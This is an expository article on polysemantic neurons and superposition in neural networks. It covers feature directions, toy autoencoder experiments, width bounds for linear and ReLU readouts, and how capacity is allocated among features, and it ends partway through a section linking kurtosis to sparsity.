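# Polysemanticity as a capacity trade-off in neural networks

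## Polysemantic neurons and the argument from limited capacity

Polysemanticity is the tendency of single neurons in an artificial neural network to respond to several unrelated things. A neuron that responds to only one thing is monosemantic. The difference matters in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how trained networks work, because a network would be much easier to understand if each neuron stood for one recognisable property of the input. The leading explanation for polysemanticity is that the input has more properties worth tracking than the network has room to represent separately, so properties share neurons, which does little harm when each property comes up rarely.

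A neural network passes its input through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called the activation vector, whose length m is the layer's width. In many layers, each number is the output of one neuron, which multiplies each number from the previous layer by a learned weight, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. When a neuron's output is high, researchers say that it is active or that it fires.

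### A neuron for cats and cars

The textbook case comes from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata et al., 2020) described a neuron in it that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. *What are polysemantic neurons*, an explainer from AISafety.info, describes how researchers checked whether the neuron was responding to something cats and cars share, such as sleekness. If it tracked sleekness, the images that activate it most should include snakes and ferrets, but the explainer reports that they included only cats and cars.

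Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and is now a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputed that account in an October 2026 essay, "Neural Networks Are Already Clean". He argues that the neuron, number 4e:55, detects a V shape. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, it also responds to bullet-train noses and pool-table corners, and round shapes inhibit it. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, which share the V shape. Whether 4e:55 is polysemantic therefore depends on whether two objects with a similar outline count as unrelated, and measurement alone can't settle that.

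The same difficulty affects any estimate of how common polysemantic neurons are. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata, who worked on that project, has since re-examined the model with newer AI tools, and Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. The two figures measure different things, since the 2023 project scored how well a short description predicts a neuron's activity, while the new audits look for a main meaning. In the audit of a newer model, Qwen3-32B, that meaning can have small related offshoots, according to passages from the essay quoted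 in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything* (2026). Mowshowitz warns against treating the change as a like-for-like jump. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and says several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, as IBTimes UK reported in *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026). It seems safe to say that many neurons have no short description that fits them well, but how many of those mix unrelated things is still an open question.

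### Features and feature directions

Neurons are supposed to respond to features. A feature is a property of the input that a network may represent, such as "this text is in French" or "this picture contains a dog". Each feature has a value on each input, often zero. There are d features, and fᵢ is the value of feature i.

This definition leaves open which properties belong on the list. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions but did not confidently settle on any of them. The one they had in mind while writing defines a feature, roughly, as a property to which a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron.

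Features need not line up with neurons. The usual assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature has a direction in the m-dimensional space of activation vectors, and that the network writes the feature's value along it. If wᵢ is the direction of feature i, the activation vector h is approximately a weighted sum:

h ≈ f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, with one term for each of the d features.

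Only this last step has to be linear. The hypothesis is about how the network stores an answer, such as whether a text is in French. Computing that answer from the letters can still be complicated. A linear format is useful because each neuron in the next layer starts with a weighted sum and can pick out a direction in one step.

A simple test of the hypothesis is to add vectors. The best-known example is arithmetic on word embeddings (the vectors that language models assign to words), where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) tries this with pictures. It adds a vision network's activation vectors for an elephant and a pink ball, then compares the sum with the vector for a picture of both. It reports that additivity holds, both in this case and for ordinary photographs of a dog, a cat and the two together. This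 is decent support for the hypothesis, though two separate objects side by side are probably about the easiest case for it.

### Superposition is a claim about directions

A space of m dimensions has at most m directions at right angles to one another. If a layer in such a space gives directions to more than m features, some of these directions must overlap. For example, suppose the directions for "French" and "dog" have length one and are 80 degrees apart. On an input where "French" has the value 1 and "dog" the value 0, measuring along the "dog" direction gives 0.17 (the cosine of 80 degrees) instead of 0. Interference is this kind of error, caused by other active features with overlapping directions.

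Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, turn this into a definition with two conditions. A set of features is in superposition if:

- every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with the direction of at least one other feature in the set, which means that their inner product wᵢ · wⱼ is not zero; and
- there is a single readout, a map from activation vectors back to feature values, that recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

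They measure accuracy by the share of a feature's variance that the readout accounts for. If f̂ᵢ is the value that the readout returns, then

R²ᵢ = 1 − (average of (fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)²) / (variance of fᵢ),

and the condition asks that R²ᵢ be at least 1 − ε for every feature in the set, where ε is a tolerance fixed in advance. A score of 1 means perfect recovery. A readout that ignores the activations and always returns the feature's average scores 0.

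Elhage and colleagues had used "superposition" more loosely, for any representation with more features than dimensions. The definition here also requires that the features be recoverable, because a thousand feature directions in a plane are useless to a network that can't tell which of them were active. This requirement is fairly weak, since it concerns average error over the inputs that actually occur. A code can fail completely on some rare combination of features and still qualify. The definition also covers trivial cases, such as two overlapping features in a layer a hundred dimensions wide, but the case of interest is when the recoverable features outnumber the dimensions.

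The definition nowhere mentions neurons, and an example from Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, shows why it shouldn't. Take a layer of two neurons, A and B, and two features. Suppose first that neuron A carries feature 1 and neuron B carries feature 2. Both neurons are monosemantic. Now turn both feature directions by 45 degrees. The activations become

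A = 0.71 f₁ − 0.71 f₂ and B = 0.71 f₁ + 0.71 f₂.

Each neuron now responds to both features, so if the features are unrelated, both neurons are polysemantic. But the two directions are still at right angles, and a readout can undo the rotation exactly: f₁ is 0.71 (A + B) and f₂ is 0.71 (B − A). The layer still stores two features in two dimensions, without compression or interference.

Mixed neurons alone are therefore no evidence of superposition, though superposition does imply mixed neurons. If a layer of m neurons has more than m feature directions, at least one neuron must take part in two or more features, because each direction involves at least one neuron.

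The rotation doesn't fully explain real polysemantic neurons, because many layers can't be rotated without changing what the model computes. A word embedding can: one can rotate all the vectors and apply the reverse rotation to the weights that read them, and the model computes the same thing as before. Elhage and colleagues say that such a space has no privileged basis, and they reserve the word "neuron" for spaces that have one. A ReLU creates a privileged basis because it acts on each neuron's number separately. In the rotated example, feature 2 pushes neuron A below zero, and a ReLU would erase that part of the signal. This gives features some reason to line up with neurons, which makes the neurons that stay mixed harder to explain.

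### Where the idea comes from

The ideas behind the capacity argument predate the study of polysemantic neurons. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used sparse coding to describe patches of natural photographs as sums of a few elements from a learned set. The learned elements were short oriented edges, much like the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics that developed a decade later, studies when one can recover a long list of mostly zero values from fewer measurements than the list has entries. In 2018 Sanjeev Arora and colleagues argued that the embedding vector of an ambiguous word such as "tie" is close to a weighted sum of vectors for its different senses, and they used sparse coding to separate those senses.

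*Zoom In* connected this line of thought with polysemantic neurons in 2020. Its main example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars quite cleanly but connects to many polysemantic neurons in the next layer, some of which look like dog detectors. The network seemed to form a clean car feature and then spread it over neurons that already responded to other things, which looks more like a way of saving neurons than a failure to separate cars from dogs. This was an interpretation of one circuit. When Elhage and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2022, they knew of no unambiguous demonstration of superposition in a neural network. They provided one by training very small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

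### The argument in five premises

The resulting argument has five parts, and evidence for one of them is often not evidence for the next.

1. There are more useful features than dimensions (d is larger than m).
2. Features that are rarely active can share dimensions cheaply.
3. Training leads to such sharing because it lowers the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.
4. This sharing is why neurons are polysemantic.
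5. A wider, sparse basis recovers the features.

Nobody has a list of a language model's features, so nobody has confirmed by counting that they outnumber its dimensions, though this seems obvious given how many people, places and turns of phrase the model can handle. The working definition that Elhage and colleagues favoured also makes the claim partly circular. It defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would give its own neuron, so if larger networks keep giving neurons to new properties, a smaller network has fewer dimensions than features almost by definition.

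Premise 4 can fail even if the first three are true. A network might hold thousands of features in superposition while the mixed neurons that people notice have some other cause. Cammarata proposes one, which he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron begins with one meaning and gains related ones. For example, a neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". On this view, the meanings share a neuron because the network treats them as similar, whereas the capacity argument requires that they share it because they rarely occur together.

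The argument depends mostly on two ideas, sparsity and expansion. Sparsity is how rarely features are active. Suppose a layer stores 10,000 features, each active on one input in a thousand. Then about ten are active on a typical input, and the other 9,990 cause no interference, however much their directions overlap. If the features are independent, any two are both active on one input in a million. Real features are not independent ("December" and "Christmas" turn up in the same texts), and Prieto and colleagues find that this can help, since one active feature may then add to the reading of another active feature.

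If a layer has packed many features into m dimensions, a sparse autoencoder may be able to unpack them by representing each activation vector in terms of a much larger set of directions, called an expanded basis. When Anthropic announced its work on this method in 2023, it called the difficulty of interpreting single neurons a serious roadblock and presented the decomposition of groups of neurons into features as a way past it.

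Expansion also depends on sparsity. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many combinations of directions add up to the same activation vector. The method chooses among them by preferring combinations with few active directions, which makes sense only if the network's own features are sparse. Success would not prove the rest of the argument, because the same method could also undo a plain rotation in which nothing had been compressed. The expansion may also sometimes be unnecessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, report that the ordinary neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the layers that apply a function such as the ReLU to each number separately) give as sparse a basis of features as sparse autoencoders do.

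## Why rarely active features can share dimensions

The second of the five premises is the easiest to check, because its smallest case needs only two features, one dimension and some algebra. This case also shows that sharing a dimension requires both rare activation and a readout that can set negative signals to zero, which a linear readout can't do.

### Two features in one dimension

Let f₁ and f₂ be independent on/off features, each equal to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, in a layer that holds a single number h. A dedicated code gives each stored feature its own orthogonal direction and drops the rest, so here it can keep only one feature: h = f₁. A shared code lets directions overlap. Shi and colleagues work through the version in which the two features point in opposite directions:

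h = f₁ − f₂.

The readout returns ReLU(h) for f₁ and ReLU(−h) for f₂, which is correct unless both features are on. If only f₁ is on, h is 1 and the readout returns 1 and 0. If only f₂ is on, h is −1 and the readout returns 0 and 1. If neither is on, it returns two zeros. If both are on, they cancel and the readout again returns two zeros, giving a squared error of 1 for each feature. This happens with probability p², so the expected total squared error is 2p².

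The dedicated code always gets f₁ right. If its readout always returns 0 for f₂, it is wrong by 1 whenever f₂ is on, which gives an expected error of p. At p = 0.05, the shared code has an error of 0.005 and the dedicated code has an error of 0.05. The shared code's error is 2p times the dedicated code's, so sharing looks better the rarer the features are, and the two errors are equal at p = 1/2.

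This comparison somewhat overstates the dedicated code's error, because a readout with no information about f₂ should output the average of f₂, which is p, instead of 0. That lowers the error to p(1 − p) and moves the break-even point to p = 1/3. At p = 0.05 the change hardly matters, since the error only falls from 0.05 to 0.0475.

The shared code's readout has room for improvement too. When h is 0, the features are either both off or both on, and the best guess for each is the probability that they are on, p²/(p² + (1 − p)²). The total error becomes

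2p²(1 − p)² / (p² + (1 − p)²).

Dividing this by p(1 − p) gives 2p(1 − p)/(p² + (1 − p)²), which is below 1 unless p is 1/2, because the denominator exceeds the numerator by (1 − 2p)². So when both codes use their best readout, sharing gives a lower error for every p except 1/2. This holds even for features that are nearly always on, since being off is then the rare event. But the gain depends heavily on p. Sharing removes about 90% of the dedicated code's error at p = 0.05 and only 8% at p = 0.4.

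If any readout is allowed, two features can share a dimension without being rare. The code h = f₁ + 2f₂ takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four possible inputs, so a readout can recover both features perfectly at every p. However, its output for f₁ has to be on when h is 1 or 3 and off when h is 0 or 2, and a single ReLU can't do this. Sparsity matters because the next layer of a network applies simple functions to its input.

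### A linear readout gains nothing

The best linear estimate of f₁ from h = f₁ − f₂ is p + h/2, which explains exactly half of the variance of f₁, however rare the features are. The other feature, f₂, contributes half of the variance in h, and a linear readout cannot filter it out. The linear readout is wrong whenever exactly one of the features is on, which at p = 0.05 is 9.5% of inputs, whereas the ReLU readout is wrong only when both are on, which is 0.25% of inputs. The ReLU readout therefore explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 95%.

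Two features that each lose half their variance lose p(1 − p) in total. A dedicated code that drops one feature and guesses its average loses the same amount, so the benefit of sharing in this example comes entirely from the nonlinearity. The example also shows why a low score from a linear probe (a linear readout trained to detect one chosen feature) doesn't mean that the feature is absent, as Shi and colleagues point out.

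### The ReLU autoencoder

In the calculation above, someone chose the code by hand. Elhage and colleagues asked whether training finds such codes. Their toy model is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a narrow layer. It computes

h = Wf and f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here f is the list of feature values and W is a table of weights whose columns are the feature directions. The readout uses the same directions (Wᵀ is W with rows and columns swapped) and adds a learned constant, the bias bᵢ, to each reading. Written out for one feature, the output is

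f̂ᵢ = ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ) fⱼ + bᵢ), where the sum runs over all the other features j.

The first term is the signal and the sum is the interference. The ReLU removes interference that makes the total negative, and a slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference.

In the artificial data, each feature was either zero or a random value between 0 and 1. Training minimised the sum of Iᵢ(fᵢ − f̂ᵢ)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The basic experiment had 20 features and 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before.

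Without the ReLU, the model always stored only the five most important features. With the ReLU, it did the same as long as the features were always active. When the features were active less often, the model began to store extra ones along overlapping directions. At first this affected only the less important features, but eventually it affected the most important ones too. The first overlaps were opposite pairs, as in h = f₁ − f₂, and more complicated arrangements followed. Eighty features in 20 dimensions gave similar results.

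Splitting the loss by the number of active features makes these shapes easier to understand. When features are very rare, nearly every input has at most one active feature. On an input with one active feature, negative interference adds nothing to the loss because the ReLU sets it to zero, so training pushes directions apart until their inner products are negative or small. Elhage and colleagues compare this to the Thomson problem, the problem of how electrons that repel one another would arrange themselves on a sphere.

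With five equally important features in two dimensions, each active 5% of the time, the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent moved the other four directions away from it, and making it rarer moved them closer. Below a certain frequency, the pentagon collapsed, and the model stopped representing the rare feature and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

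The sudden collapse is typical. The model either drops a feature, stores it along a shared direction, or gives it its own dimension. Elhage and colleagues mapped the boundaries between these three outcomes by returning to the case of two features in one dimension. They varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 times that of the first, varied how often both were active, and trained ten models at each setting. The transitions were sharp and roughly matched a calculation that compares the losses of h = f₁, h = f₂ and h = f₁ − f₂.

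The on/off version shows where such boundaries come from. If errors on f₂ count I times as much as errors on f₁, sharing has an expected loss of (1 + I)p², compared with Ip for dropping f₂ and p for dropping f₁. Sharing has the lowest loss when p is smaller than both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). For equally important features the limit is 1/2, as before. If one feature is ten times as important as the other, the limit falls to 1/11, because above that value the added errors on the important feature outweigh the benefit of representing the minor one.

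The model can also learn a code other than these three. Shi and colleagues describe a calculation by Tom McGrath, published as a comment on the original paper, for a version of the model without biases. When both features are important and often active, the weights can settle near h = 0.71(f₁ + f₂), which records the features' total activity but not how much each contributes. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the pentagons and tetrahedra seemed "too elegant to be true" and were probably at least partly peculiar to their toy model.

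### Three features in a plane

Three features can share a plane if their directions are unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an inner product of −1/2. If one feature is active with value t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and the ReLU returns the correct values. If two on/off features are active, the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the readout identifies the right features but reports half their true value. If all three are active, their directions sum to zero, and no readout can distinguish the resulting activation vector from the one for no active features.

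*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with colours. If the three directions stand for red, green and blue, a dark red (one third red and nothing else) lands on the same point as a salmon pink (full red with two thirds each of green and blue), and white lands on the same point as black. The ambiguity disappears if no colour mixes more than two components, so limiting how many features are active at once makes the code readable.

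Spreading the overlap evenly among three on/off features gives an expected error of 1.5p² + 1.5p³ with the ReLU readout, or about 0.004 at p = 0.05. The error is 0.005 if two features share a dimension in opposite directions and the third has its own, and 0.05 if one feature is dropped. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from sharing dimensions, and spreading the overlap evenly reduces the error only slightly further.

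### How much overlap is unavoidable

For d directions of length one in m dimensions, there is a minimum amount of overlap that no arrangement can beat. If one squares the inner product of every direction with every other and adds up the results, counting each pair twice, the total is at least

d(d − m)/m.

The proof uses the matrix WᵀW, which contains all the inner products and has d ones on its diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore add up to d. At most m of them are nonzero, so their squares sum to at least d²/m. The squares of the matrix's entries have the same sum. The diagonal contributes d, so the squares of the off-diagonal entries sum to at least d²/m − d, which is the bound.

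For five features in two dimensions, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5, and the regular pentagon meets it exactly. Each direction has an inner product of 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two directions. Its squared overlaps therefore sum to 1.5, which gives a total of 7.5 across the five directions.

The error caused by this overlap depends on the readout. If the features are uncorrelated, all with variance σ², and a linear readout measures along the features' own directions, its total error is σ² times the total squared overlap, or 7.5σ² for the pentagon. Shi and colleagues show that the lowest error a linear readout can reach with freely chosen directions is σ²(d − m). For the pentagon that is 3σ², the same error as storing two features without overlap and dropping the other three. As in the one-dimensional example, sharing dimensions never lowers the average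 error of a linear readout when the features are uncorrelated.

With a ReLU, the interference from overlap depends on its sign. In the pentagon, 87% of the squared overlap comes from negative inner products, which do no harm when only one feature is active. In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can avoid positive overlap altogether. Beyond that number, some interference is positive, and the negative bias has to offset it.

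### How wide the layer must be

When many features are active at once, even small overlaps can add up. The width a layer needs then depends on the kind of readout and on whether the readout has to work for every combination of active features or only for nearly all of them.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) considers a single linear readout that must return the value of each of d features to within an error ε. It must do so on every input with at most k active features, whose values lie between −1 and 1. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng prove that a width of order k² log d is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary, so the required width grows almost as fast as k².

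A width of around (k/ε)² log d is sufficient because, in that many dimensions, each pair of d random directions overlaps by less than ε/k. The total interference from k active features is then at most ε.

The necessary width is harder to prove, because the readout may use different directions from the features. Garg and colleagues start from a table of how strongly each readout direction responds to each feature. In a narrow layer this table has low rank, and a low-rank table with large diagonal entries must also have large entries elsewhere. They show that some readout direction must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, and an input that activates exactly these k features makes the error exceed ε.

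Sparse optimisation is a more powerful readout than a linear one. It searches for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the observed activation vector. For suitable directions, including random ones, classical results in compressed sensing guarantee exact recovery of every combination of k active features at a width of order k log(d/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the required width, whereas it nearly quadruples the width a linear readout needs. However, sparse optimisation has to solve a new problem for each input, while a neuron reads a direction in one step.

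Adding a bias and a ReLU to the linear readout doesn't close the gap for this guarantee. Garg and colleagues prove that the nearly quadratic lower bound still applies when the task is only to tell whether each feature is on or off. A ReLU with a bias can separate "on" from "off" only if a threshold on the linear reading already does. In the two-feature example, the ReLU improved the average error but still failed whenever both features were on, which a guarantee for every combination doesn't allow.

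Training, however, minimises average error, which can be low even if a code fails on a few combinations. In *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, Vompa (2026) fixes one set of k active features and draws the directions at random. Some of the interference is then positive and some negative, so it mostly cancels, and its typical size grows with the square root of k rather than with k, as in the worst case. A width of order k log d is therefore enough for a linear readout to recover every feature to within ε with high probability.

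With a million on/off features and ten active at once, each reading must be within 0.5 of the truth to tell 0 from 1. The construction of Garg and colleagues needs about 26,000 dimensions for a 99% chance that the random directions work on every combination. Vompa's formula (without noise) needs about 1,500 for a 99% chance of success on any one given combination. Both widths are sufficient, but the true minimum may be lower.

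Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach matching conclusions for the toy autoencoder itself. They study on/off features and ask when ReLU(WᵀWf + b) is positive for exactly the features that are on. If the active features are chosen at random and the directions are spread out evenly enough, this works for up to about m/log d active features. If it has to work for every combination of active features, the limit is closer to √m. So k active features again need a width of about k log d in the first case and k² in the second.

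Vompa's result is compatible with the earlier finding that sharing never helps a linear readout, because the two depend on different measures of accuracy. In the example with 1,500 dimensions, the typical interference on each reading is about 0.08, so a threshold at 0.5 easily separates "on" from "off". But summed over a million features, this interference gives a total squared error of about 6,700, while a readout that always returned zero would have an error of only 10, one for each active feature. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading, applying a ReLU and doubling the result sets every inactive feature to exactly zero and reduces the total error to about 0.24. A linear readout can therefore find the active features, but the shared code has a lower squared error than a dedicated one only with a nonlinearity.

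All of this relies on feature directions being random or evenly spread, and the favourable results also rely on typical combinations of features. Some combinations still fail, which may be connected to adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a network). Feature directions in trained networks also aren't random, and real features don't occur independently.

### Features that occur together

The error of the two-feature code h = f₁ − f₂ with the ReLU readout depends on how often the features occur together. If both are on with probability c, the error is 2c, so features that never occur together can share the dimension with no error. If more than half of the occurrences of one coincide with the other, the shared code is worse than dropping a feature. When the two always occur together, h is always zero and carries no information about either feature.

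In that last case, though, the features can share a dimension better if both point in the same direction, so that h = 0.71(f₁ + f₂). Each feature is then read as 0.71h, which equals ½f₁ + ½f₂. Because the features are always equal, both readings are exact, with half of each coming from the feature itself and half from the other feature's interference. This works without a ReLU, and the features don't need to be rarely active.

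Elhage and colleagues saw both effects in their toy models. When only one feature in a set could be active at a time, the models tended to place those features in opposite directions. When features always became active together, the models placed them at right angles to each other if there was enough room, though they could still overlap with features from other sets. With less room, the models placed them close together. With too little room for both, the models stored only their sum, as would principal component analysis, a standard method that keeps the directions along which data vary most.

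In these experiments, the features in a set switched on together but took independent values, so merging them always lost information. Prieto and colleagues studied features with more redundancy. If m numbers determine all d feature values, a linear readout can recover every feature perfectly from m dimensions, and the interference on each feature is proportional to the feature itself. They call this linear superposition.

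The linear code also uses smaller weights. A code that relies on a ReLU to filter out interference needs directions of about length one, so its squared weights sum to roughly the number of stored features. The linear code's squared weights sum to only m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours the linear code.

To test this on realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the same ReLU autoencoder on text from Wikipedia. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which common words appeared in a short stretch of text. The words served as the features, so the researchers knew what the model had to store. Words with related meanings formed clusters when the layer had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and came back when the researchers added weight decay.

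The twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, matching how often they appear together in the text, and a linear readout recovered them with an R² of 0.98. "Christmas" pointed in a similar direction to "December", so "December" strengthened the reading for "Christmas". When all the months appeared in a passage, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancelled, which prevented a false detection. However, a circle doesn't prove that features are sharing dimensions. Prieto and colleagues also found circles in a network trained on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock), where the inputs had no such correlations. There, the circle held two numbers that the calculation needed, a sine and a cosine.

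The text model still relied heavily on the ReLU. With 800 dimensions and a lenient threshold of R² = 0.5, the 522 most frequent words were in linear superposition, while another 4,073 could be recovered only with a nonlinear readout. Both mechanisms helped reconstruct some words. For example, "Beatles" had an R² above 0.5 on real text but near zero when it was the only active word. The surrounding words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained it, and the ReLU and negative bias suppressed false positives in similar passages that didn't mention the band. The setting is deliberately simple, and Prieto and colleagues don't have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates.

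Correlation therefore makes sharing dimensions easier than the independent case suggests, but only when features appear alongside the ones that usually accompany them. A readout of "Beatles" that depends on nearby words will miss the name in an unusual context. Vompa raises the same concern with "Christmas in July", where the readout can't use "December" and has to rely on the "Christmas" feature's own signal.

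## How a fixed number of dimensions is divided among features

The toy autoencoder gave some features a dimension of their own, made others share, and dropped the rest. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) treats this as an allocation problem. A layer has m dimensions, each feature takes up some fraction of a dimension, and the best division is the one with the lowest loss.

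### Measuring a feature's share

The capacity of feature i is the fraction of a dimension that it occupies:

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the sum runs over all d features, including i itself.

If the direction of feature i is at right angles to all the others, only the term for i remains in the sum, and the capacity is 1. Overlap with other directions increases the denominator and lowers the capacity towards 0. A feature the layer ignores has wᵢ = 0, and its capacity is 0 by convention. Rotating all the directions together, or stretching them all by the same factor, does not change any feature's capacity. Elhage and colleagues had earlier called the same quantity "dimensionality".

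In an antipodal pair (two unit vectors pointing in opposite directions), each vector has an inner product of 1 with itself and −1 with the other. Each capacity is therefore 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and the two capacities add up to 1, the number of dimensions the pair spans. In the regular pentagon, the squared inner products of each vector with the other four sum to 1.5, so each capacity is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5. The five capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

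The capacities add up to m, the number of dimensions, or less. For example, if "French" and "dog" are the only two features in a plane and their directions are 80 degrees apart, each has a capacity of 0.97, which leaves 0.06 of a dimension unused.

The upper limit can be proved geometrically. The inner products of feature i with all d features form a vector in a d-dimensional space with one axis per feature, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine of the angle between this vector and axis i. All d of these vectors are linear combinations of the m rows of W, so they lie in a subspace of at most m dimensions. The direction in that subspace closest to axis i is the projection of the axis's unit vector onto the subspace, so Cᵢ is at most the squared length of this projection. Over all d axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace, so the sum of the Cᵢ is at most m.

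If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity Cᵢ is also the squared correlation between fᵢ and the linear readout along wᵢ. The capacity of 1/2 in an antipodal pair therefore equals the fraction of the variance that a linear readout could explain in the one-dimensional example.

With a nonlinear readout, capacity no longer determines the share of variance explained. For an antipodal pair of on/off features, each capacity is 1/2 whatever the probability p that a feature is on, but the share of variance that a ReLU readout explains falls as p rises. Shi and colleagues stress that capacity is a statistic of the directions alone. It doesn't measure how accurately a network can read a feature, how much information the layer stores, or whether later layers use the feature. It also depends on having a complete list of directions. If a feature seems to have a whole dimension,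 its calculated capacity drops to 1/2 when another feature of the same length is found pointing the opposite way.

### The rule of equal marginal value

If extra capacity never raises the loss L, the best allocation uses all m dimensions, and the only choice left is how to split them among features. The marginal value of capacity for feature i is −∂L/∂Cᵢ, the rate at which L falls as the feature gains capacity, with the weights otherwise chosen to minimize L.

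Take two features whose capacities are both strictly between 0 and 1. If their marginal values differed, moving a little capacity from the feature with the lower value to the one with the higher value would reduce the loss, so the allocation could not have been the best one. At the optimum there must be a single threshold t such that

- −∂L/∂Cᵢ = t for every feature with 0 < Cᵢ < 1;
- −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≥ t for every feature with Cᵢ = 1; and
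- −∂L/∂Cᵢ ≤ t for every feature with Cᵢ = 0.

Extra capacity would be more useful for a feature pinned at 1 than for the others, but that feature already has a full dimension and can't use any more. For a feature pinned at 0, even the first small amount of capacity would be more useful elsewhere. The argument also requires that some set of directions can produce whatever allocation the rule picks. Scherlis and colleagues prove that such a set exists for any capacities between 0 and 1 that add up to m.

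Whether any features end up with a capacity between 0 and 1 depends on how the marginal value of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it. With diminishing returns, each addition helps less than the one before. Moving capacity from one feature to another then lowers the marginal value for the feature that gains and raises it for the feature that loses, until the two values are equal and the features share the capacity.

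With increasing returns, moving capacity from one feature to another makes the next move more worthwhile. Two features can still have equal marginal values, but that point can't be the optimum because any small shift away from it lowers the loss. Capacity keeps moving until every feature has a whole dimension or none. This kind of polysemanticity therefore requires diminishing returns, and whether returns diminish depends on the task and the distribution of the features.

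### A model with an exact solution

Scherlis and colleagues worked out the returns for a small network with a quadratic task. The features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ, which is the fourth moment of a centred variable divided by its squared variance. The network has to output

y = v₁f₁² + v₂f₂² + …, with one term for each of the d features.

The coefficient vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network has only m neurons, each of which squares its own weighted sum of the features. The output is the sum of these squares plus a constant. This network has to compute something with neurons that several features share, whereas the autoencoder has to store features and read them back.

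A single neuron that represents two features, each of importance 1, computes (f₁ + f₂)² = f₁² + f₂² + 2f₁f₂. The task requires only the squared terms, so 2f₁f₂ is interference, which is zero unless both features are active.

For any weights, let nᵢ be the squared length of wᵢ. The network's error contains (nᵢ − vᵢ)fᵢ² for each feature and 2(wᵢ · wⱼ)fᵢfⱼ for each pair. The variance of fᵢ² is κ − 1, the variance of fᵢfⱼ is 1, and all these terms are uncorrelated. With the best constant, the expected squared error is therefore

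L = (κ − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ · wⱼ)², where the last sum counts each pair of different features twice.

By the definition of capacity, the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1). The loss then splits into a separate term for each feature:

(κ − 1)(nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2nᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1).

This is unusually convenient, since a feature's own capacity captures all the interference that matters to it. Choosing the best length for a given capacity reduces the term to

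2(κ − 1)(1 − Cᵢ)vᵢ² / (2 + (κ − 3)Cᵢ).

A dropped feature adds (κ − 1)vᵢ² to the loss, and a feature with a whole dimension adds nothing. The shape of the loss curve between those two points depends only on κ.

- At κ = 9 and vᵢ = 1, the loss starts at 8. The first half of a dimension brings it down to 1.6, and the second half removes what is left. Returns diminish.
- At κ = 3, the denominator is constant and the curve is a straight line, so every bit of capacity is worth the same.
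- At κ = 2 and vᵢ = 1, the loss starts at 1. The first half of a dimension brings it down to only 0.67, so the second half is worth twice as much. Returns increase.

Sharing dimensions therefore gives a lower L than assigning whole dimensions to features only when κ is above 3. This threshold comes from the weights in L, which are κ − 1 for errors in the squares and 2 for unwanted products. The weights are equal at κ = 3. Above 3, errors in the squares have the larger weight, so representing more squares lowers L even though it introduces some unwanted products.

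### From kurtosis to sparsity

Rarely active features tend to have high kurtosis. Suppose that a feature is +a or −a with probability p/2 each and zero otherwise. Its variance is pa² and its fourth moment is pa⁴, so

κ = pa⁴/(pa²)² = 1/p.

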